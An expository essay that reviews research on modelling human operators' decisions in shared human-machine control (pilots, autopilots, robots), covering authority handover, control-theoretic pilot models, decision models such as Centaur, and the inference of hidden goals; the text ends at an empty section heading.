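# The Difficulty of Modelling Human Decisions in Human-Machine Systems

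## What does it mean that an operator can be neither controlled nor modelled?

In a human-machine system, a person and an automatic controller act on the same equipment. For example, a pilot and an autopilot share control of an aircraft, and a remote operator and onboard software share control of a ground robot. Engineers can usually calculate how the aircraft or robot will respond to a command. They have much less information about the person, who can intervene at any moment for reasons that no sensor detects. The difficulty is greatest when control has to pass between the person and the machine, because the machine may then have to determine who should steer without information about what the person is about to do.

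Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, studied robots and aircraft in which control changes hands unexpectedly, for instance because an operator takes over a task or an autopilot disconnects. Both sides then need new plans, and perhaps a new division of control, either to accommodate the change or to counter it. Tessier and Dehais called this a real challenge because the person is "hardly controllable" and no "model" of how that person reaches decisions is available. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais repeated this statement almost word for word in *What the heck is it doing?*, a study of people whose automation had surprised them.

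The claim is that the machine (the artificial agent with its control system) can neither command nor predict what the operator does. The operator is the person who supervises, steers or can take over.

### Uncontrolled and unmodelled

Control theory starts from the state of a system. The textbook chapter *System Modeling* defines the state as the set of variables that hold whatever one needs from a system's past to predict its future. For an aircraft these would include altitude, speed and pitch angle. The controller picks a control input u, such as an elevator position and a thrust setting, and the state x changes at a rate that depends on both:

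dx/dt = f(x, u)

An autopilot equipped with a good f can work out what a command will do before sending it. With a pilot aboard and the air unsteady, though, the single input splits into several:

dx/dt = f(x, m, p, w)

Here m is the machine's command, p the pilot's command and w the wind. The autopilot chooses only m, so p and w are uncontrolled inputs. Designers of supervisory software similarly distinguish events that a controller can forbid from those it cannot. In Eclipse's *Event controllability*, a documentation page for a tool of this kind, the typical uncontrollable event is a user pushing a button, since the supervisor can neither prevent the push nor determine when it happens.

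"Hardly controllable" is rightly a weaker term than "uncontrollable". According to Eclipse's page, a supervisor can influence some uncontrollable events indirectly. It cannot command a limit sensor, for example, but it can stop the motor before the moving part reaches the sensor. A machine can similarly influence a person by displaying a warning or disabling a switch. The warning is less dependable because, as Pizziol and colleagues observe, the operator may miss or misinterpret it.

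The designer also cannot remove p from the equation. Tessier and Dehais give three reasons for keeping a human supervisor: algorithms cannot handle situations they were not designed for, a person must make some decisions, such as military ones, and the operator must be able to take over from the algorithms.

An autopilot can control neither the pilot nor the wind, but engineers can model the wind in a way they cannot model the pilot. They have long described gusts as random processes with a known intensity and a known distribution of energy across frequencies. They cannot predict each gust, but they can estimate how hard the air is likely to shake a given wing and design for that.

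A pilot has goals, holds beliefs about what the autopilot is doing, some perhaps false, and reacts to it. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) argues that robots cannot treat people as moving obstacles because people react to what others do, as when a driver brakes for a car that starts to merge in front. The paper models the interaction as a two-player game. In the notation above, the person acts to maximise a reward r(x, m, p; θ), which depends on the state x, the machine's action m, the person's own action p, and hidden parameters θ that represent what this particular person wants. A gust model has no counterpart to m or θ. A change of autopilot mode may well change the pilot's next move, but it does not change the gust. Statistics on pilots collected under one autopilot may therefore fail under another, including the same autopilot with new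 powers to take control.

Controllers often do well with crude models. *System Modeling* attributes this to feedback, which keeps correcting the error, and contrasts it with feedforward control, where the controller computes its inputs in advance and may need a more accurate model. Deciding who should be in control is closer to feedforward control. If an autopilot returns control to a pilot who isn't ready, it may detect the mistake only after the aircraft has gone seconds without anyone flying it.

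### What counts as a decision model

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of how artificial agents reason about one another, defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about another agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, its goals or the class of behaviour to which it belongs. Here, "decision model" has a narrower meaning, a model that predicts what the operator will choose, given the situation and the operator's goals and beliefs.

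*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a robot a compact model of human decisions. The robot assumes that a person has a goal and holds beliefs about how other people will behave. Sometimes the person follows habit, which the robot represents as a default policy shaped by social norms. Otherwise the person deliberates imperfectly, and the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person, at a rate set by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost always picks the best action. The model also covers what the person may expect of the robot, by limiting the robot to actions it has already committed to. It has every element of a decision model, but its numbers may not fit a particular pilot on a particular night. Its stated purpose is to give the robot the right incentives.

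Three other kinds of description often do duty for a decision model:

- A record of behaviour gives the frequency of past outcomes. *Coordinated Multi-Agent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* describes robots that build structures with occasional help from remote operators. According to Tessier and Dehais, this approach allocates each task by statistics on which agent will be the more efficient. Their objection is that such statistics "summarize very different situations". An operator who succeeds nine times in ten may fail in precisely the circumstances that now obtain.
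- An estimate of mental state says what condition the operator is in. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, used an ordinary web camera and computer vision to infer whether the operator of a remote robot was cognitively available, and fed the result to the controller that switches the robot's level of autonomy. This can reveal that the operator is looking elsewhere. It leaves open what the operator will do on looking back.
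- A list of skills says which tasks the operator is able to perform. Tessier and Dehais mention robots with such lists, which can plan for themselves and the operator together and track the operator's progress. Being able to land the aircraft and choosing to land it now are different facts.

### Authority and autonomy

Tessier and Dehais define authority over a resource, such as the steering, as a relation between two agents. X has authority over the resource with respect to Y if X can control it to the detriment of Y. They grade this relation by strength and build formal rules on the grades. One agent gains authority at the other's expense, and an agent may have authority with respect to one rival but not another. In *Authority management in human-robot systems*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) give the example of an autopilot in Vertical Speed mode, which has authority over the flight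 control surfaces while it takes the aircraft to a set altitude. If the crew disconnect the autopilot, that authority passes to them.

Autonomy, as distinct from authority, is a machine's ability to make decisions and act with little human supervision. A search robot that plans its own route is highly autonomous, but it has little authority over its wheels if the operator can take control of them at any time. Conversely, the automatic protections of some aircraft, which take over when the crew are about to leave the safe range of flight, may involve little independent judgement but can override a human pilot. Mercier and colleagues prefer the term "authority" because autonomy concerns only the artificial agent, while authority treats both agents on the same footing, including the human, whose mistakes designers tend to overlook.

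Authority can move by handover, which one side requests or both expect, as when a flight procedure prescribes it. It can also move by override, when one side takes control without the other's agreement. Overrides in particular may produce an authority conflict, in which operator and machine pursue incompatible goals using the same resource. They can also damage the operator's situation awareness, the understanding of what the system is doing and will do next. Either side can start such a conflict. Pizziol and colleagues count an autopilot as an agent because it makes some mode changes without the pilot's prior consent, and sometimes despite the pilot's actions.

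### Three arrangements for changing autonomy

A machine's level of autonomy need not stay fixed during a mission. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, distinguish three arrangements according to who may change it, and Tessier and Dehais adopt the distinction. (Other authors use "adjustable autonomy" for all three.)

Under adaptive autonomy, only the machine can change the level of autonomy. It can react faster than a person, and its behaviour is well defined for the situations its designers foresaw. But the operator cannot take over at will, even after seeing the machine do something wrong. To determine whether to request help, the machine needs information about whether the operator is free, can do the task and will respond in time.

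Adjustable autonomy reverses this, since only the operator can change the level of autonomy. The machine needs the least information about the operator here, because it only carries out the operator's choice. But the designer has assumed that the operator will choose well and soon enough, and Tessier and Dehais note that performance may drop when the operator reacts slowly or wrongly.

With mixed initiative, either the human or the machine may start a change, and the demands on the machine are greatest. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, call initiative mixed only when each member of the team is authorised to intervene and seize control from the other. They found many systems described as mixed-initiative that let only the human do so. A robot that meets their definition has to recognise when the operator is performing poorly, judge whether it would do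 better, and choose a moment when intervening will help. The term has since spread to the oversight of AI systems, where *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes designs in which the system makes proposals and the human decides whether to accept them. It is not clear that these designs meet Jiang and Arkin's definition.

Designers often monitor task performance instead of predicting what the operator will do. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes a robot that can switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation. A planner provides the performance expected if nothing goes wrong, and comparing actual performance with this standard reveals any shortfall without a model of the operator.

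In Hardin and Goodrich's experiment, each participant supervised 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people in a wilderness, and sorted the objects the searchers found into clues and distractions. In the adaptive condition, participants only sorted objects; when they accepted one as a clue, some of the searchers automatically switched from a coarse sweep to a fine one around that spot. In the adjustable condition, participants ordered every such change. The mixed-initiative condition allowed both. In a first study, with 12 participants, the conditions differed only on measures that Hardin and Goodrich had rated of low importance, such as distance covered. For a second study, with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich made the searchers slower and less likely to notice things, so that human judgement would matter more. The conditions then differed on most measures, and the overall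 result favoured mixed initiative.

The searchers had no model of how the supervisor made decisions, and took their cue from the supervisor's verdict on an object. They had two advantages that an aircraft near the runway lacks. They could keep searching usefully while they waited for a verdict, which Hardin and Goodrich identify as an apparent requirement for success, and a badly timed switch only set their search back somewhat.

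Much of the earlier literature avoided the problem by assuming that the operator would make the right decisions. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, complained that in most studies the machine accepts the operator's inputs "as they are", without evaluating them. In 2012, Tessier and Dehais wrote that a machine with adaptive autonomy or mixed initiative should have a model of the operator's capacities and state, but rarely does because designers often treat the operator as an "infallible resort". Using this assumption in place of a decision model amounts to predicting that the person, once in control, will do the right thing.

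### No model, or none good enough?

Tessier and Dehais do not seem to mean their 2012 statement literally. Taken literally, it would mean that no model of human decisions exists, which is too strong. They put "model" in quotation marks, and in the same paper they build a partial model that uses eye movements and heart rate to detect attentional tunnelling, a focus on one task so narrow that alarms go unnoticed. They also call for more models of specific operator behaviours.

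Other work also suggests that people can be modelled, at least in part. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) lists successful models of workload, attention, trust and reliance, but adds that each captures only some facets of the interaction. Dragan's group gave a simulated car a model of how human drivers respond to its manoeuvres, and the car did significantly better than one that treated the drivers as obstacles. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model as a decision model of the person. The prompt describes a household in which a robot has just moved the laptop to the sofa, although the human had planned to put it on the desk. The language model then predicts what the human would actually do, giving one decision and a one-sentence rationale.

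The same prompt also shows what such a model may require. It lists the person's planned actions for about the next two hours, and states that the list is complete and that the person moves objects to minimise effort. A machine in the field has no such list. Mercier and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the only information about an operator's intentions comes from the operator's inputs to the system, which the machine can try to match against known procedures. This matching works best while the operator is following a procedure, and a sudden override may depart from one.

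The weaker reading is that models exist but none is adequate for deciding who should be in control. To support that decision, a model has to predict what the operator will do if left alone, what the operator will do if the machine takes over, and whether the operator will notice the difference. It has to make these predictions in the rare and confused situations where the question comes up. *Authority and Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Millot, Vanderhaegen and Debernard, 2017) likewise describes modelling human problem-solving in supervision tasks as a "difficult objective", which does not mean it is impossible.

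The weaker reading is better because it fits the models people have built and could be shown to be false. A model that made those predictions reliably enough for a given aircraft or robot would refute it for that kind of task, even if not for all.

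## Which parts of an operator's behaviour can be modelled?

A pilot's steering can be modelled mathematically because pilots adapt in a regular way. In 1930, Crowley and Skan reported that pilots' adaptability made a mathematical treatment of controlled flight almost impossible. A pilot who flew one aircraft by certain laws would change them, perhaps without noticing, in the next. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote this remark and then describe three decades of work that got around the problem. Tessier and Dehais later made a similar complaint about modelling decisions.

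### Steering

The standard experiment is a tracking task in which the operator moves a stick to keep the output of a simulated vehicle close to a randomly wandering target. The display shows only the error, which is the gap between the two. The experimenter then changes how the vehicle responds to the stick. McRuer and Krendel illustrate the result with recordings of a professional instructor pilot and, for position control, a relatively untrained non-pilot.

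| The stick sets the vehicle's | The operator's stick movement follows | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| position | the accumulated error | 0.18 |
| rate of movement, as in steering a car's heading | the error itself | 0.14 |
| acceleration, as in turning a spacecraft with its dampers off | the rate at which the error changes | 0.43 |

The operator behaves differently each time, but operator and vehicle together behave in almost the same way. Near one particular frequency they act like an integrator with a delay. This is the crossover model, which McRuer and colleagues developed:

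Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) = ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p describes how the operator responds to an error that oscillates at frequency ω, and Y_c describes how the vehicle responds to the stick. The delay τ covers perception, processing and muscle movement. The gain around the loop falls to one at the crossover frequency, ω_c. In plain terms, the vehicle moves towards the target at a speed equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds earlier.

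Operators settle on this pattern because a feedback loop has to meet two requirements. Its gain must be high at low frequencies, so that the vehicle follows slow movements of the target closely. The gain must also drop below one before the frequency at which corrections arrive half a cycle late, because there they add to the error. An integrator meets both requirements, since its gain falls steadily with frequency while its own lag stays at 90 degrees. The operator supplies whatever the vehicle lacks. A rate-controlled vehicle already integrates, so the operator only needs to respond in proportion to the error. An acceleration-controlled vehicle integrates twice, which makes corrections half a cycle late before any human delay is added, so the operator has to anticipate by responding to the error's rate of change. One drawback of anticipating is the longer delay shown in the table.

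With a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the integrator contributes 90 degrees of lag at crossover and the delay contributes 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. The total is about 136 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of about 44 degrees before the lag reaches 180. If the operator responds more strongly, the crossover frequency rises and the margin shrinks, reaching zero when ω_c·τ = π/2, or about 7.9 radians per second for this delay. Even if the operator corrects no harder and the crossover frequency stays at 4 radians per second, stability is lost once the delay reaches about 0.39 seconds.

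The model also predicts how accurately the operator tracks the target. If the target's movements stay below a frequency ω_i that is well under the crossover frequency ω_c, the mean squared error is roughly (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)² of the target's mean square. With ω_i at 1 radian per second and ω_c at 4, the root-mean-square error is about 14 per cent of the target's root-mean-square movement.

The evidence for this is strong. McRuer and Krendel tabulate nearly twenty sets of measurements, from gun turrets, simulators and aircraft in flight, and report a "remarkable consistency" among those from the preceding decade. They also found that when a designer changes the vehicle's sensitivity, operators adjust their own gain to compensate, which keeps the crossover frequency the same.

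The model applies only under strict conditions, however. The operators studied were trained, highly motivated and giving the task their full attention. The vehicle's dynamics must stay constant, which McRuer and Krendel expect in most non-emergency conditions, and the model needs at least five to ten seconds of steady behaviour to be meaningful. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) introduces pilot models on the similar condition that no anomalous event has occurred. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) proposes a pilot model that reproduces the crossover pattern under uncertainty, which may loosen the requirement that the vehicle's dynamics be known, but it still describes only someone who is already steering.

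A change of authority breaks several of these conditions. When an autopilot disconnects, the stick's effect changes abruptly, and the first few seconds matter most. McRuer and Krendel list this among the unsolved problems. Engineers had modelled such switches only case by case, and did not fully understand the pilot's "decision rules" and "switching criteria".

### Acting as well as human limits allow

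The crossover model has a set of rules for adjusting it to each vehicle. In their optimal control model, David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison replaced those rules with a single assumption that a well-trained and well-motivated operator does nearly as well as human limitations permit. *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application of the Optimal Control Model* (Baron, 1979) describes how the model works.

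It starts with the displayed quantities and adds random noise to them, because people read instruments imperfectly. An operator who divides attention among several displays gets more noise on each. A fixed delay follows. The simulated operator then estimates the vehicle's current state with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and a predictor makes up for the delay. This step requires an internal model of the vehicle and of the disturbances acting on it. Finally, the simulated operator chooses the stick movements that minimise a cost, typically of the form

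J = average of [e² + g·(du/dt)²]

where e is the error, u is the stick position and g sets how much the operator dislikes moving the stick quickly. A little more noise, for unsteady hands, goes onto the output.

Anyone who applies the model must first describe the vehicle, the disturbances, the information the operator perceives and the cost J. The numbers that represent human limits come from earlier experiments, and Baron reports that they hardly change from task to task. With nearly the same values, the model reproduced position, rate and acceleration tracking. Baron and Kleinman, in *Prediction and Analysis of Human Performance in a VTOL Hover Task*, then used it to predict how accurately pilots would hold a hovering aircraft steady. Most of the predictions fell within one standard deviation of the data from an independent experiment. Kleinman and Killingsworth also predicted how pilots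 would land a short-take-off aircraft before comparing their predictions with the test data, and Baron describes the agreement as very good. Baron helped to develop the model and so is not a neutral judge, but the model is unlikely to have matched independent data and made accurate predictions in advance by luck.

Baron also names two weaknesses that matter for authority. The first is the cost J, because operators may minimise a different quantity from the one the theorist chose. If J rewards staying on an approach, a pilot who has privately decided to abandon it will score very badly. The second is the theory's assumption that the operator's internal model is perfect. This works for trained operators but causes problems with novices. It should also cause problems with an expert who is mistaken about which mode the autopilot is in, as in the surprises that Pizziol and colleagues studied.

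Road vehicles show the same division. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, reviewed more than 200 publications on cars that driver and automation steer together. These systems often blend the driver's command u_h with the automation's command u_c as λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c, where λ sets the driver's share. The driver models they list, from 2001 to 2019, mostly describe how a person steers along a path while looking ahead. Their general form is u_h = H(r_h, x), where x is the state of the car and r_h is the trajectory the driver wants. The function H is well understood. But the models treat r_h as already known, and a driver's decision to swerve, stop or take the wheel back changes r_h. Wang and colleagues list methods for identifying driver intent among the open questions.

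### Detecting a fault and choosing a response

Before operators take over, they usually have to notice that something is wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, treats this as a judgement on noisy evidence. The operator reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds some criterion. Two numbers then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the operator can tell a fault from ordinary fluctuation:

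d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal distribution. The other number is the criterion. If an operator catches 84 per cent of faults and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of normal occasions, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious operator with the same d′ might raise false alarms on only 2 per cent of normal occasions, but would catch only half of the faults.

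Sensitivity depends largely on the display and the eye, so it is more likely than the criterion to carry over from a laboratory to a cockpit. An ideal observer would set the criterion based on the probability of a fault and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Predicting where a particular pilot sets it requires knowing how likely that pilot thinks a fault is and how much a false alarm would matter to that pilot.

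The optimal control model extends naturally to such judgements because its estimator already produces the statistics needed for a good decision. Baron describes how Levison and Tanner kept the estimator, replaced the steering part with an optimal decision rule, and asked people to judge whether a noisy signal was within tolerance. The predictions compared favourably with the data across several noise levels and bandwidths. Gai and Curry used the same method to predict how long people take to detect a failure, first in a simple laboratory task and then in a simulation of pilots monitoring an automatic approach, and reported good agreement in both. Their work suggests that at least one kind of laboratory result holds in a more realistic setting. Muralidharan and Baron modelled an operator who oversees several remotely piloted vehicles and only occasionally steers one. Of the applications Baron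 reviews, this is the closest to a supervisor who may take control, but nobody had tested it against experimental data when he wrote.

Detection theory leaves out how long a choice takes. Diffusion models include it by representing a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, each of which triggers a response. If evidence arrives at an average rate v with noise of size s, and the boundaries are a distance a apart, a person who starts midway between them makes errors with probability 1/(1 + e^(av/s²)) and takes an average of (a/2v)·tanh(av/2s²) to decide. When v and s both equal 1 and a is 2, the error rate is about 12 per cent and the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds. Halving a cuts the time to 0.23 seconds and raises the error rate to 27 per cent. The models predict the whole spread of response times for right and wrong answers separately, including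 the occasional very slow response.

Psychologists test these models by changing one condition at a time. Harder stimuli should slow the accumulation of evidence, while an instruction to hurry should bring the boundaries closer together. The results mostly follow this pattern, although hurrying people sometimes changes more than the boundaries. To fit the parameters, the experimenter needs many trials of the same choice between two fixed responses. These conditions are missing when a pilot faces an unfamiliar warning and can disconnect the autopilot, reset a mode, ask the other pilot or wait.

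Cognitive architectures describe a longer stretch of thought. The best known is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues built as a general account of the mind. It combines a memory for facts, a set of if-then rules, and modules for vision and movement. The rules run one at a time, each taking about 50 milliseconds. In ACT-R's standard memory equation, the activation of a fact used once falls with the logarithm of the time since its use, and the lower the activation, the longer the fact takes to recall. With the usual settings, and ignoring noise and context, a fact used once 100 seconds ago takes five times as long to recall as one used once 4 seconds ago. An operator trying to remember which mode the autopilot is in might face such a delay.

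Researchers have compared ACT-R with people on memory, arithmetic and other laboratory tasks. Dario Salvucci also used it to model a driver, and compared the model's steering, lane changes and gaze with those of people in a simulator. Driving is closer to an operator's work than the laboratory tasks are. However, the modeller has to write the driver's rules, including those that determine when to change lane. Given a goal and a procedure, ACT-R can predict how long the driver will take and which steps will interfere with each other, but it is much less able to predict whether the driver will abandon the procedure.

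### Centaur and simulated people

A newer approach learns from records of human choices instead of using hand-written rules. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, present Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments. They transcribed 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices, into a text dataset called Psych-101. They then took Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and added about 0.15 per cent more parameters. They trained only the new parameters, and only on the words that recorded participants' responses. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

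For each experiment, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability Centaur assigned to the choices those participants made, using negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.56 for established models that psychologists had designed for each task and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. In probability terms, Centaur assigned the real choice a probability of about 64 per cent on a typical trial, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. It scored better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

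Its performance on tasks outside the training data is more relevant here.

| Task outside the training data | Centaur | Untrained Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known planning task, retold with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options with unknown payoffs | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a domain absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

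Centaur's lead over the specialised models is partly due to how they were compared. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, and on the unfamiliar tasks it kept the values fitted to the most similar experiment in the training set. For the three-option task, that experiment had two options. Of the three unfamiliar tasks, the logic task was the least like the training data, and Centaur gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19 per cent. It still did better than Llama on that task, and on six further kinds of task, including moral decisions and economic games.

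Binz and colleagues also let Centaur run on its own choices instead of showing it a real person's. On a task with two uncertain options, it earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. On the planning task, it reproduced the spread between people who plan ahead and people who repeat whatever was last rewarded. In a game where participants had to predict other players, it was right about human players 64 per cent of the time and about an artificial player only 35 per cent, as in the original study with people. The uncertainty in its predictions also helped explain response times, with a conditional R² of 0.87 against 0.77 for the specialised models. This measure includes variation explained by stable differences between groups in the data as well as by the model's predictions.

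Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur is a model of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their original claim before publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Binz and colleagues assume, without defence, that similar outputs indicate a similar process. Outputs alone may not distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not.

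For an autopilot that has to decide whether to return control, a model that predicts behaviour without reproducing cognition would be good enough, provided its predictions were right. The criticism still matters because, if a model matches people for reasons unrelated to how they think, there is no particular reason to expect it to be right in situations unlike its data, and emergencies are usually such situations. The results on new tasks partly ease this concern, but Marcel Binz, Centaur's lead author, told Whalen in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that outside researchers still needed to validate the model.

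Other researchers use language models as simulated people without training them on experiments. The household robot in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), discussed above, uses one to predict how its owner will react. Both approaches require someone to put the situation into words first. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes experiments that text cannot express. This limits their use for modelling operators, who respond to stick forces, vibration and engine sound.

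### From laboratory choices to a live system

Centaur's success weakens the claim that human choices are unpredictable in general. Better versions are likely, because the smaller Centaur that Binz and colleagues trained transferred less well than the large one, and newer language models now outperform Centaur's base model, Llama 3.1. But the choices in Psych-101 differ from an operator's in ways that a stronger base model would not remove.

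In most of these experiments the participant picks from a short list of responses, and Centaur is given the list. It is also given every earlier choice the participant made in the session, but an operator about to override an autopilot may have done nothing for an hour. In the laboratory the next trial usually waits for an answer, whereas an aircraft keeps moving, so waiting is a choice with consequences. Psych-101's participants are heavily skewed towards Western, educated populations, and the dataset does not yet include the personal information that would let a model distinguish between participants in advance. A pilot's years of training in procedures could make the pilot easier to predict than a student choosing between slot machines, at least while the procedures apply.

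Average scores can also hide important failures. Suppose pilots override the autopilot in one out of every thousand ten-minute stretches of flight. A model that always gives an override a probability of one in a thousand would have a negative log-likelihood of about 0.008, far better than Centaur's 0.44. It would be perfectly calibrated but would give the autopilot no warning of an override. To be useful, a decision model has to raise that probability shortly before an override, for the pilot who is about to make it.

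A convincing test would therefore look more like the early work on landing and hovering. Researchers would record operators in a simulator while the automation failed in various ways and sometimes took control. They would then use the model to predict, in advance, how new operators would respond to new failures. They would score it on the moments when the operator and the automation were competing for control, and exclude the long quiet periods between them. The automation's behaviour would have to vary as well, since operators adapt to it. Even a model that did well would have to infer each operator's goals from their behaviour, and such inference has limits.

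Designers could use a weaker model sooner. Binz and colleagues suggest running an experiment on Centaur before recruiting participants, to find the designs most likely to show an effect. A team planning a handover procedure could similarly try it on simulated operators first. A wrong prediction at that stage would waste some simulator time, because real pilots would still have to test the procedure before anyone flew with it.

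## Why do an operator's decisions resist modelling?

An operator's decisions are hard to model mainly because a machine can record what the operator does but not what the operator wants or believes. For example, an operator steering a remote robot towards a doorway might keep going after an alarm warns that a motor is overheating. The operator may care more about reaching the doorway than about the motor, may have missed the alarm, or may have heard it and be making a bad choice by their own standards. How the machine should respond depends on which explanation is true. Repeating the alarm would help an operator who missed it, but would only distract one who had already weighed the risk.

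Operators' decisions are also hard to model because operators differ from one another, the events that matter most are rare, people act in ways that no designer listed, and they change their behaviour when the machine changes.

### Hidden goals and beliefs

Economists and computer scientists both try to work out people's goals from their behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. They look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, that would give the observed behaviour a high score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and finds that they share the basic problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

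*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, adds that a person's goals can be inferred from a choice only in light of what the person knew and which options were open. If the analyst leaves out a factor, its effect on the choice can be mistaken for evidence of the person's goals. For example, if a model has no variable for whether the operator heard the alarm, an operator who missed it could appear indifferent to the motor.

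Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this problem for people who compare two answers from an AI system. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

log-odds = η + β·Δ

Δ is how much better the option is by the person's own considered standards, β is how much attention the person gives to that difference, and η is a default tendency such as habit. Xing did not study operators, but the formula can describe one who keeps steering after three alarms out of four. The log-odds of steering on are then ln 3, or about 1.1, and each row of this table produces that number:

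| Explanation | Δ (value of steering on) | β (attention) | η (habit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator values the task more | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| The operator missed the alarm | any value | 0 | 1.1 |
| The operator chooses badly by their own lights | −1 | 1 | 2.1 |

More recordings of the same kind would measure the 1.1 more precisely but would not distinguish between the rows. Xing proves this for comparisons in general. Even when β is known, the number of choices needed to tell which option a person prefers grows as 1/β², so halving the attention quadruples the number of choices needed.

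Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. The votes contained more circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, than chance would explain. The model predicts these circles when attention varies between comparisons, but other causes could also produce them.

### Different people and rare events

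A model of the average operator may describe no actual operator well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much the person will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and one cannot infer its size in any one person from the average in a sample. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

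The same person can decide differently at different times. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods allow for human error but still assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed. That assumption is false for an operator who is getting used to a new machine.

Fitting a separate model to each operator avoids the averaging but leaves less data for each model, and almost none about emergencies. At the earlier example's rate of one override per thousand ten-minute stretches of flight, observing ten overrides takes about 1,700 flying hours. If those ten are spread over several kinds of failure, there may be only one or two examples of each. Simulators can supply more, but pilots in a simulator expect something to fail, so they may decide differently than they would in flight.

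Engineers might hope to extrapolate from ordinary behaviour instead. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far this can go for AI agents, under three assumptions that make the observer's task easy: the agent always picks the best action according to its own model of the world, that model is accurate in the setting where the agent is observed, and the observer has unlimited data from that setting.

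An observer who knows everything about an AI system's past results may still be unable to predict its choices after conditions change. In one example, a system chooses between two treatments. Patients then start taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of them had before. Two models of the world fit all the earlier data. The second treatment has the higher expected score under one model, by 0.8 to 0.2, and the first treatment has the higher expected score under the other, by 0.8 to 0.4. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

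The problem is worse when the condition is rare. The formula of Bellot and colleagues implies that, in the simplest case, with two actions that do not themselves affect the condition, an observer can rule out an action only if the newly imposed condition already held more than half of the time. A fault that previously occurred on one flight in a thousand falls far below that threshold. This is a worst case, because it allows the agent any model of the world that fits the data. An engineer who knows how pilots are trained can exclude many such models, but then relies on that knowledge as well as on the recordings.

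### Actions nobody listed

Most models of choice need a list of the options the person is choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the list is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

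In simulations on small grids, a robot had to infer how much a simulated person minded crossing lava. In one test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava altogether. As a result, the robot's estimate of what the person wanted was badly wrong.

The loss depended heavily on the kind of error. In randomised tests, the median loss was zero for every kind, so most wrong lists did not change what the robot did next. The losses were by far the largest when each list contained something the other lacked and the best option was on the robot's list but not the person's. In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what it should have. For example, if a pilot has forgotten a mode that would fix a problem, an autopilot that assumes the pilot considered the mode may conclude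 that the pilot does not want the problem fixed.

Freedman and colleagues note that when an operator does something that is not on the machine's list, the machine can at least detect that its model is wrong and switch to a safe default, if it has one.

### When the machine changes

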